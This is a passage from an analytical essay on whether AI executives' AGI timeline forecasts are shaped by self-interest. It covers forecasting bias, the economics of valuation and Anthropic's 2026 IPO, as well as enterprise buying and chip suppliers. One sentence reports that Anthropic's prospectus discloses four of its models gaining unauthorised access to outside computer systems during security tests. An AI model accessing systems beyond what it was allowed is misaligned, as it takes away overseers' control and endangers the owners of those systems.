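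The lack of feedback probably makes overconfidence worse. Boutros and colleagues found that finance chiefs gave considerably wider forecast ranges after the market had landed outside their previous range. An executive who predicts AGI in 2029 won't get that kind of correction for years.

A distant outcome doesn't always make people more overconfident, though. When Ben-David and colleagues asked the executives to forecast the average return over ten years, they gave ranges 9.4 points wide, not far short of the historical 12.4. But good and bad years partly cancel out in a ten-year average, which doesn't happen with a single technological breakthrough.

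Rogers and Stocken's main finding seems the most likely to apply to AI executives. If managers bias forecasts more when investors can't easily check them, forecasts of AGI should be especially prone to bias, because they are harder to check than any earnings forecast. This is still an extrapolation, and it doesn't show that executives are lying about AGI, because ambiguous evidence makes it easier to fool oneself as well as others. In the earnings study, pessimistic forecasts from managers with an interest in pessimism helped to rule out wishful thinking. There is no similar group of AI companies with both an obvious interest in saying that AGI is far away and a record of forecasts to compare.

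### Promises that pay for themselves

Most of these studies treat a forecast as a guess about something the forecaster can't change, but the sociology of expectations also treats it as an action that can affect the outcome. Harro van Lente helped to found this field in the 1990s, and Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed it in 2006. In a typical case, a researcher promises a technology, a funder starts a programme, and rivals join because they are afraid of missing out. Engineers then treat the promise as a target they have to meet, so the technology may arrive partly because someone said it would.

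Suppose AGI requires $1 trillion of computing and research. If investors expect it in five years and provide $200 billion a year, it arrives in five years. If they expect it in twenty years and provide $50 billion a year, it takes twenty. Either forecast comes true if investors believe it, so an executive who says "five years" out of self-interest could still turn out to be right.

But this works only if a lack of money is holding back AGI. If spending four times as much only doubles the speed of progress, AGI takes ten years, twice as long as the executive predicted. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the extra money may make little difference.

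There is some evidence that money from people who believed in AGI produced real progress. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on "scaling laws", which found that models improved as developers made them larger, and the success of ChatGPT then persuaded many investors to pay for larger ones. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) also cites both events as reasons why people came to believe in AGI.

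Belsunces Gonçalves draws on van Lente's work to explain why AGI attracts so many promises. Technologies with broad or vague uses produce more varied expectations than narrow ones, and their supporters can change the promise when the first version disappoints. Insulin has one use, so it is obvious if it fails, but a company that promises AGI can point to medicine, office work or scientific research, depending on which is going well.

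### Do timelines follow funding cycles?

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the result "deep hype". Ordinary hype about a product fades after a year or two. In deep hype, promoters promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now and investment can continue for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves describes nine kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty about dates, and writes that changing AGI timelines "often reflect funding cycles", competitive pressure and the wish to lead the race.

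The paper gives no citation or test for this. The evidence it offers is a handful of predictions:

- In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.
- In September 2024 Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.
- A month later Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later.
- In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.
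- In June 2025 Hassabis said that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030.

These are different people talking about different levels of AI, so the list can't show that any one person's timeline shifted. Elsewhere the paper mentions that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, three months after Altman's statement about knowing how to build AGI. That fits the theory, but a company that raises money every year will make most of its statements within six months of a funding round. Google funds DeepMind, so Hassabis's prediction has no obvious funding round near it.

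A proper test would list every dated forecast by the leaders of several companies and compare those dates with when the companies raised money. It would also have to account for improvements in the models. Training a much better model gives a company's leaders an honest reason to expect AGI sooner, and it also makes it a good time to look for investors. Forecasts and funding would then move together even if neither caused the other.

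Belsunces Gonçalves also writes of an "ever-receding" horizon, meaning that the predicted date moves later about as fast as time passes, but the paper's own examples don't support this. Legg's 2011 forecast was for 2028 and Hassabis's 2025 forecast was for 2030, so the date moved by two years in fourteen. Hassabis then brought his forecast forward in 2026. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical, and its point about funding cycles is best read as a testable hypothesis.

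### The sincerity defence

Defenders of the executives can reply that several of them took advanced AI seriously before they had anything to sell. DeepMind was about a year old and had no product when Legg made his 2011 forecast. The company needed investors, so he had some interest in predicting an early date, but far less than a founder would have today. By late 2026, the date he predicted no longer looked especially early.

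Garrison Lovely (2024) gives another example in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The quoted statement is about danger and doesn't include a date. By June, Altman was helping to set up OpenAI, so he may already have been thinking about a company when he wrote it. Still, it is hard to see what he would have gained by inventing the fear then.

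Lovely's main argument is that if frightening talk about AI were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies would do a lot of it. Lovely reviewed their public statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader among them to say explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

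This is good evidence against the theory that the whole industry invented the danger to sell AI. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because only Nadella's remark is about when AGI might arrive, and someone can expect AGI next year without being afraid of it. An executive at OpenAI could also have had a reason to exaggerate, one that Nadella lacked because Microsoft already made money from Office.

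Lovely also asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders were sincere. The employee, who had discussed the danger in private with "basically everyone relevant", said the concern was usually genuine. One anonymous insider's account is weak evidence, but private conversations are a better guide to belief than speeches, and emails and court testimony may be better still.

However, Lovely found that Altman and Amodei had both become more cheerful in public as their companies grew. They may have changed their minds, but Lovely thinks it more likely that they were responding to pressure from investors and regulators. If so, their early statements are good evidence of what they believed at the time, but their recent ones are less reliable.

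If every founder is sincere, none of them is lying, but they may still have an optimism bias. The finance chiefs in Ben-David's survey show how badly sincere experts can misjudge their own certainty. The selection effect also predicts sincere founders. The 160 in the earlier example all believed what they said and held their views before they had anything to sell, yet they were fifteen years too early on average. An old blog post may prove that a founder is sincere, but it does not make the founder's date more accurate.

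The example assumes that the researchers differ only by luck. If some understand the technology better than others and can therefore see that AGI is near, the founders might be the most accurate group. The people who bet on large models before 2020 were right that the models would become very capable, and many of their colleagues were wrong. Lucky and skilled founders would be equally sincere, so listeners would have to check how their more specific predictions turned out to tell them apart.

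## Raising capital: timeline claims in private rounds and public offerings

AI companies need money now, so investors have to price them before finding out which founders were skilled and which were lucky, and while the date of AGI is still in doubt. A company's price can change by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on the date investors expect.

### What a date is worth

Suppose investors think that a company has a 10% chance of building AGI, that it would be worth $10 trillion on the day it did so, and that it would otherwise be worth nothing. They want a return of 15% a year. The value of the company today is

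V = p × W ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where p is the chance of success, W is the payoff, r is the yearly return and t is the number of years until AGI. A 10% chance of $10 trillion is worth as much as the certain $1 trillion in the earlier example: about $658 billion if AGI is three years away and $247 billion if it is ten. Each extra year of waiting takes 13% off the value. An executive who admitted that AGI was ten years away could still justify a price of $658 billion, but only by persuading investors that the chance of success was 27%.

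The date matters more to investors who want higher returns, as venture capital funds usually do.

| Yearly return investors want | Value if AGI is 3 years away | Value if AGI is 10 years away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $864 billion | $614 billion | 1.4 |
| 15% | $658 billion | $247 billion | 2.7 |
| 30% | $455 billion | $73 billion | 6.3 |

Even a claim that investors mostly discount can add a lot to a company's valuation. Suppose investors initially see a 30% chance that AGI is near, raise it to 34% when an executive says "soon", and lower it to 18% if the executive says "not soon". If "near" means three years and the alternative is ten, the company would be worth about $387 billion after "soon" and $321 billion after "not soon". An executive who admits to doubts would therefore give up $66 billion in valuation. The effect on ownership is more modest, since the company would have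 to sell 5.9% of itself instead of 4.9% to raise $20 billion.

The example exaggerates how much the date matters by assuming that the company is worthless without AGI. A company that already sells a popular product would be worth something even without AGI.

### The advantage of being first

A prediction that transformative AI is near doesn't by itself give investors a reason to hurry. Suppose a stake in an AI company costs $10 billion and is equally likely to end up worth $24 billion or nothing. An investor who buys now gains $2 billion on average. An investor who can wait a year, see whether the technology works, and still buy at the old price gains $7 billion on average (ignoring interest), because they buy only if it works.

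An AI company that wants to raise money now has to convince investors that next year will be too late. It can argue that whoever builds transformative AI first will keep the lead permanently. Investors who believe this will see no reason to wait.

In April 2023 TechCrunch published parts of a pitch deck in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years. The company planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", and that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. Investors had little else to judge the company by, since its revenue for the whole of 2023 was $41 million, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

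The years the deck named have nearly passed. Anthropic built some of the best models of 2026, and customers paid it more than $33 billion in the first nine months of the year. But competitors still seem able to catch it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. The deck referred to "companies", so it didn't predict a single winner, and it could still be right that newcomers won't catch the leading group. But the argument now looks weak as a reason to choose Anthropic over OpenAI.

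### Companies with nothing to sell

OpenAI advised early investors in its profit-making arm to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Warning investors that they may never get their money back normally goes against a company's interests, but this warning also implied that OpenAI might build AGI while they still held their shares. Anyone who took it literally had no financial reason to invest, since profits would be useless if money lost its value. Those who did invest for profit presumably expected money to keep its value, or expected to sell before AGI could change that.

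Investors in Safe Superintelligence are betting even more directly on future AI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion the following spring at a reported $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025, before it had released a product.

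Investors could have paid these prices without thinking that superintelligence was near, or even that the founders would probably succeed. Suppose success would make Safe Superintelligence worth $10 trillion, and investors want a return of 15% a year. Then $32 billion is a fair price if they see a 0.6% chance of success in five years' time, a 2.6% chance in fifteen years' time, or a 21% chance in thirty. The real odds would have to be somewhat higher, because the company will sell more shares along the way.

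Investors also back people who reject the industry's main approach. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level AI, and his new company raised more than $1 billion in March 2026. A famous founder with an unusual idea can evidently raise large sums without promising that the present approach will soon produce AGI.

### Did valuations follow the claims or the revenue?

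The largest rounds went to companies with products. OpenAI raised $40 billion in spring 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and a year later raised $122 billion at $852 billion. Anthropic's valuation rose faster. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at $965 billion, four days before it submitted a draft prospectus, according to *Anthropic Just Filed For An IPO That Could Hit $1 Trillion* (2026).

If talk of AGI were driving these prices, we would expect investors to pay more and more for each dollar of revenue. We can check this using Anthropic's prospectus. For each round, the table uses four times the revenue of the quarter in which the round closed.

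| Anthropic's round | Money raised | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 41 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5.5 billion | 33 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $19 billion | 20 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |

The valuation rose about sixteenfold in fourteen months, while revenue rose about thirtyfold. Investors were paying about half as much per dollar of revenue at the end as at the beginning, so they didn't need to become more excited about AGI to accept the higher valuation. Still, 21 times revenue is a lot to pay for a company that had only just made its first quarterly operating profit. Investors who paid that much were counting on years of further growth, and the executives' forecasts may have helped persuade them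 to expect it.

### What Anthropic told public investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026. Three days later it published a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Nolan (2026) reported that the company believed the time left to deliberate about AI safety was shrinking and planned to bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society groups. The prospectus became public on 26 October.

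Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Shareholders who lose faith in the founders' forecasts can sell their shares but can't easily replace the people in charge.

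Anthropic's founders write in their letter that they believe AI will "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). They say it could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, has already begun to make discoveries in biology. They also expect economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". Turner concludes that Anthropic is asking investors to believe in something far beyond ordinary software.

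Recursive self-improvement is part of Anthropic's business plan. The company says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Mowshowitz reads letting AI develop its successors ("closing the loop") as the core of the plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The argument is the same as in the 2023 deck, with self-improvement in place of the best models of 2025/26, so investors who accept it have the same reason to invest soon.

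Anthropic also lists self-improvement among the dangers. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a flaw in one model could pass into the next and compound over several generations. The company adds that it might not notice a large acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred", which makes it unlikely that it could predict the year of one.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that warnings fill about 94 pages of the company's roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, according to *Anthropic's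 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), and concedes that its models may improve faster than its safety measures.

Mills calls the warnings the most extreme ever to appear in a prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays the danger down, mentioning human extinction only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as routine engineering. Both can be right, because the filing is more alarming than other companies' prospectuses but milder than what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei, for example, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

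A company that leaves a known danger out of its prospectus gives investors grounds to sue, so it has a reason to include these warnings even if it would rather not alarm anyone. We therefore shouldn't treat them as ordinary statements against interest.

### A market of $30 trillion

Companies going public usually estimate their total addressable market, the yearly revenue they could earn from every possible customer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August that Anthropic was likely to put this figure above $30 trillion. Dina (2026) points out in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that the 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares together earned $2.4 trillion in the previous year. Anthropic reached its higher figure by counting all the work that AI could do, so most of this market is what employers now pay people.

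The $30 trillion market estimate is a claim about how capable AI will become, but it doesn't include a date. Suppose Anthropic eventually wins 3% of that market, keeps a quarter of the revenue as profit, and is worth twenty times its yearly profit. It would then be worth $4.5 trillion. Discounted at 15% a year, that is worth $2.2 trillion today if it takes five years, but only about $550 billion if it takes fifteen. Press reports before the sale put the company's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). An investor could accept the $30 trillion estimate and still think that price far too high if they expected the market to take fifteen years to develop.

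### Dates in the essays but not in the prospectus

Amodei has given dates elsewhere. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, and so could AI that builds the next generation of AI without human help.

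The prospectus has much the same content, including cured diseases, self-improvement and authoritarian governments with new surveillance tools, but it seems to leave out the timing. Turner and Carpenter quote the filing at length, and none of the passages they chose includes a timeline for powerful AI. Mills doesn't mention a date either when describing the risks, although one would have made an obvious headline.

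Anthropic's computing contracts are the nearest thing to a timeline. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that the company has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029, and Huxiu describes other commitments that run for eight to ten years. These contracts show that Anthropic expects heavy demand for its models into the 2030s, but not whether it expects AGI in 2027 or 2033, since it could use the computing power in either case.

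The absence of a date from Anthropic's prospectus doesn't imply that Amodei doubts his own dates. A prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits and an essay on a personal website mostly doesn't, so a careful lawyer would have removed a date whatever Amodei believed. Anthropic also had little to gain by including one. Potential investors could read the essays for free, so the company got whatever benefit the dates brought without having to defend them in a legal document. A date in the prospectus would have been much better evidence of sincere belief than any essay, because Anthropic would have taken on legal risk by including it.

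### The offering

On 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Demand was higher than that, and the company sold about 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record. The shares rose by as much as 34% when trading began on 19 November and closed at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because investors were worried about AI.

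At $97 a share, the same sale would have brought in almost $14 billion more. This suggests that Anthropic did not use its forecasts to raise as much money as it could. However, banks often price new shares a little low so that they rise on the first day of trading, and Anthropic may have underestimated demand.

The November filing also shows that existing shareholders planned to sell fewer than 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer, or about 3%. The rest were new shares whose proceeds went to the company. Insiders who privately thought that AGI was far away and the price absurd would have wanted to sell much more, so the small sale is modest evidence that existing shareholders believed in the company's prospects. It isn't stronger evidence because heavy selling would have frightened buyers, and because insiders can sell later.

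### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Musk had already made a promise about future AI before a share sale once, at Tesla in 2019. SpaceX told investors that its market was worth $28.5 trillion, nearly five times the $6 trillion the taxi company Uber had claimed in 2019. Dina notes that this estimate had not kept the share price up by August, so a huge market estimate evidently can't support a valuation for long by itself.

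According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company in October, thanks to its AI business. Part of that business is renting computers to competitors such as Anthropic, so SpaceX can profit from other companies' belief that AGI is near even if its own models fall behind.

OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public. Parekh wrote in June that it was rumoured to have filed a confidential draft or to be about to file one, and by late October listed it among the companies that had filed. Investors can't read a confidential draft, so they have no OpenAI prospectus to compare with Altman's public statements. Stan reports that the company plans to list in 2027. In the week of Anthropic's debut, Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That claim could help OpenAI sell its own shares later, although Anthropic's first day of trading supported it.

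Until OpenAI lists, its executives have a financial interest in what investors expect of AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, the company was about a year from the most important share sale in its history. His financial interest doesn't show whether he was right about Astra.

### Pricing the company without AGI

Defenders can argue that the executives' timeline claims matter little because the people who buy large stakes in AI companies do their own research. This defence was weak in 2023, when Anthropic had almost no sales, but much stronger by 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of that year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over the past year. Computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, as Huxiu reports, and the company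 made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an article explaining that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that the lenders could exchange for shares. When the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Much of the loss therefore came from investors' optimism about Anthropic, and little of it was cash that the company had spent.

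Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, even professionals had to guess at some of its finances. The research firm PitchBook (2026) wrote in June that the company had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cash overall. The prospectus showed that Anthropic still held $131.65 billion in cash. An investor who had only PitchBook's description might well have thought the business depended on AGI arriving before the money ran out.

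*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows how an investor could judge a $2 trillion price for Anthropic without mentioning AGI. The analysis assumes that, after next year, Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is $82 billion, buyers earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over the decade, less than the roughly 5% that American government bonds pay. If it is $193 billion, they earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

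Amodei has made forecasts that investors can test within about a year. In late 2025 he said that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year, and six months later Fortune (2026) called the remark "prophetic." Investors who checked his short-term predictions had some reason to trust him, though being right about sales doesn't mean he is right about AGI.

However, the gap between $82 billion and $193 billion largely reflects disagreement about how good AI will be next year. Customers will more than double their spending only if the models can do much more of their work. An investor who invests at a $2 trillion valuation because revenue should reach $193 billion has accepted a kind of short timeline, even if they think the term AGI is meaningless. Sophisticated investors may discount what executives say about timelines, but they still have to judge how quickly AI will improve.

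Not all the buyers were sophisticated, either. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for members of the public. These buyers could read the same 300 pages as a pension fund, but few had the time or training, and many probably knew the company mainly through its executives' public statements.

### Does the spending confirm the claims?

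Heavy spending may be evidence that executives believe their forecasts, but not that the forecasts are right. Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank in the October filing, and outside estimates ranged from $567 billion, in Garfinkle's account, to $800 billion, in Mowshowitz's.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have pointed out that the companies making the boldest claims about AI also invest the most in it, so their spending isn't independent confirmation of what they say. If Amodei is wrong about when powerful AI will arrive, the same mistake probably explains both the essays and the contracts. Someone who becomes more confident after reading the essays, and again after learning about the contracts, is partly counting his opinion twice.

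Outside investment is better evidence, but some of it has the same weakness. If investors relied on Anthropic's own predictions, their investment doesn't independently confirm those predictions. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so they may profit from the investment even if AGI is decades away.

Customers' money depends less on executives' predictions than investors' money does. A bank that pays Anthropic to write software will stop paying if the software doesn't work, whatever it thinks of Amodei's essays. The $16.3 billion that customers paid in the first half of 2026 is strong evidence that AI was already very useful, but much weaker evidence about how many years remain until AGI, because customers were paying for what the models could do at the time.

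## Selling to businesses, and the sellers of chips and cloud computing

Customers pay for what AI can do now, but a forecast can affect how much they buy and when. Most software sellers promise to save a business money, but a seller who says AGI is near is also warning the business about its competitors. If AI will soon do most office work, an insurer that hasn't learned to use it may face rivals with far lower costs. The insurer might spend in 2027 what it had planned to spend in 2029, or sign a three-year contract before its managers know which tasks the AI does well.

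The AI company gains from early spending even if the insurer spends no more in total, because the money arrives in time to help pay for the next training run. Early revenue also makes the company look more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at about 21 times its yearly revenue in May 2026, and at that rate an extra $1 million of yearly revenue would add about $21 million to its valuation.

However, the same forecast can lose the seller a sale, because a customer who expects a far better model next year may wait for it.

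### Buying now or waiting a year

Suppose an AI system costs a company $4 million a year and saves it $6 million a year. The company can sign a three-year contract that ties it to today's model, wait a year and sign for the remaining two, or buy one year at a time. The annual price stays the same, but next year's model may save more.

| Yearly saving from next year's model | Net gain from a three-year contract now | Net gain from waiting a year | Net gain from one-year contracts |
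|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million (no improvement) | $6 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| $7 million | $6 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| $10 million | $6 million | $12 million | $14 million |

A company that expects next year's model to save more than $7 million a year is better off waiting than signing the long contract. A more impressive forecast from the seller therefore makes the long contract less attractive.

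Fear of falling behind can make a long contract more attractive than waiting. If the company would lose $8 million of business to competitors during the year it waited, waiting would bring in only $4 million, and the long contract would be better. But one-year contracts would still be best, so a customer who believes that AI is improving quickly should start soon and avoid long commitments. The seller can overcome this reluctance to commit by letting customers switch to each new model as it comes out, and AI companies usually do.

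Some customers have reached the same conclusion. Michael Levine, finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks, said that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because any competitor might jump ahead (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). An IBM survey found that companies which had kept their models replaceable reported a 10% higher return on AI investment in 2025, according to AthensCEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026). The flexibility may not have caused the higher return, since well-run companies are probably more likely both to keep their models replaceable and to earn good returns.

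Buyers of chips face the same choice between buying now and waiting. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its new Vera Rubin systems produce AI output at one thirty-fifth of the previous generation's cost. Customers kept buying the previous generation despite the prospect of cheaper output, because the older chips earned money in the meantime. Nvidia also couldn't make enough of either generation, and a customer who gives up a place in the queue may get nothing.

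### How many chief executives fear falling behind?

The share of executives who say that fear of falling behind drives their investment depends heavily on how the question is worded. IBM (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. IBM reports that 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. An executive could agree because of a single hasty purchase, even one that had nothing to do with AI.

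The consulting firm BCG got much lower figures by asking 640 chief executives to choose the answer that "best reflects how you feel about investing in AI". In the United Kingdom, 26% chose "Pressured to act or risk falling behind", compared with 23% in the United States and 3% in India. More said they were confident that AI would pay off, with 44% in the United Kingdom, 52% in the United States and 76% in India. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) concludes that Western executives feel more pressure. Executives may prefer to call themselves confident rather than frightened, so these figures could understate the fear of falling behind.

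BCG's wider survey of 2,360 executives suggests companies will keep spending on AI for some time even without results. They planned to spend about 1.7% of their revenue on it in 2026, twice the share of the year before, and only 6% planned to cut back if it didn't pay off within twelve months. Half of the chief executives thought their job security depended on getting AI right, so they may feel safer overspending along with everyone else than waiting alone.

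Two other surveys seem to contradict each other. In *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, Cisco's survey of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries, 65% feared that their business was missing out because it had invested too little. The AI company Dataiku and the Harris Poll surveyed 900 chief executives for 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East. Tech Observer reports that 65% of them worried more about committing too early to AI suppliers, and 35% about investing too little while they waited for winners to emerge.

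Both results could be right, since an executive can want more AI and still be afraid of choosing the wrong supplier. Each result also suits the company that paid for the survey. Cisco sells networking equipment for data centres, while Dataiku sells software that works with many suppliers' models. Mollman (2025), in *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs*, reported that executives in Dataiku's 2025 survey were worried about moving too slowly. If executives' worries have really changed since then, that fits the example above, in which fast progress makes long commitments less attractive.

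None of these surveys isolates the effect of claims that AGI is near. A chief executive may fear falling behind because of one of Amodei's essays, a competitor's announcement or a good demonstration of Claude. BCG asked executives whether AI would eliminate or transform more than half the roles in their organisation by 2030, but it broke the answers down by job title and not by how much each company spent. Researchers could test the effect better by showing an AGI forecast to a random half of a group of buyers and comparing what the two halves bought.

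### Returns and complaints about cost

Many companies have been disappointed with the AI they bought. The chief executives in IBM's 2025 survey said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, and that 16% had spread across the whole organisation. In late 2025 the advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports that fewer than half of their current AI projects had paid off, but 68% of the chief executives planned to spend more in 2026. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 33% of chief executives reported lower costs or higher revenue from AI, and 56% reported no significant benefit.

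We can't read a trend from these figures because each survey measured something different. They also mostly describe projects that companies built with models from 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than Astra.

By June 2026 customers were complaining about their bills. Axios reported on a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". The supporting figure was that 40% of the companies had saved less than 10% of their costs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because up to 60% may have saved 10% or more, a saving many managers would welcome.

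An AI consultant also told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That spending looks more like careless use of a product that staff wanted than a purchase made out of fear of AGI.

Altman called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far" hours after Anthropic had submitted its draft prospectus. The admission probably hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Anthropic depended more on business customers, though it looks like a statement against interest since OpenAI sells AI too.

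Companies that increase their spending after poor returns evidently expect the benefits to come later. This fits the critics' view that forecasts help to sell AI, but these companies may also have seen the models improve and think their staff need practice. Forecasts probably matter most for early, speculative purchases and least for spending by heavy users, who can see what they are getting.

### What the suppliers say about AGI

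Chip makers and cloud companies, which rent out computers in their data centres, have a different financial stake in their forecasts. AI companies pay them for the chips and computing used to build AI, whether or not the result is AGI.

Jensen Huang ran Nvidia until he resigned in autumn 2026. He made three statements about AGI that year, which TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* compares:

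- In March he said that AGI had arrived. He pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), and said that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia.
- On 26 August he told investors that AGI made no sense as a milestone, because AI had already reached it for some tasks. He stressed that AI was already doing profitable work and needed more computing.
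- On 6 September he announced on the social network X that AGI had arrived, this time with Astra. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, notes that the post mentioned the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model.

Within six months, Huang said that AGI had arrived, called it a senseless goal, and then said again that it had arrived. Each time, his commercial message was that customers should buy more computing.

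Masayoshi Son has been much more willing to give dates. In October 2023 he said that AGI would arrive within ten years. He later shortened this to two to three years, and in February 2025 he told an audience of Japanese business customers that it would come even sooner. TechSpot gives his forecast as 2030. SoftBank gains from an early date because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, controls the chip designer Arm and develops data centres.

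Leaders of the big cloud companies have talked more about demand for AI than about when transformative AI will arrive. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he wasn't worried about AGI arriving fast. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies announcing their own AGI milestones was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he preferred to judge AI by economic growth. Andy Jassy of Amazon told staff in June 2025 that generative AI would shrink the company's office workforce within a few years. In September Larry Ellison of Oracle told investors that the market for running AI models would be even larger than the market for training them.

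Jassy's and Ellison's predictions would help sell cloud computing even if nobody ever built AGI. Cloud companies had more than $2 trillion of unfilled orders in August 2026, by Nvidia's count. These companies depend more on customers honouring those orders than on AGI arriving in a particular year.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some suppliers also fund part of the demand for their own products. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories. She said the laboratories were growing faster than their finances could support and lacked the long-term contracts and strong credit needed to secure large data centres by themselves.

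Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a laboratory, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as revenue. It keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia has in effect paid that much for shares priced at $10 billion.

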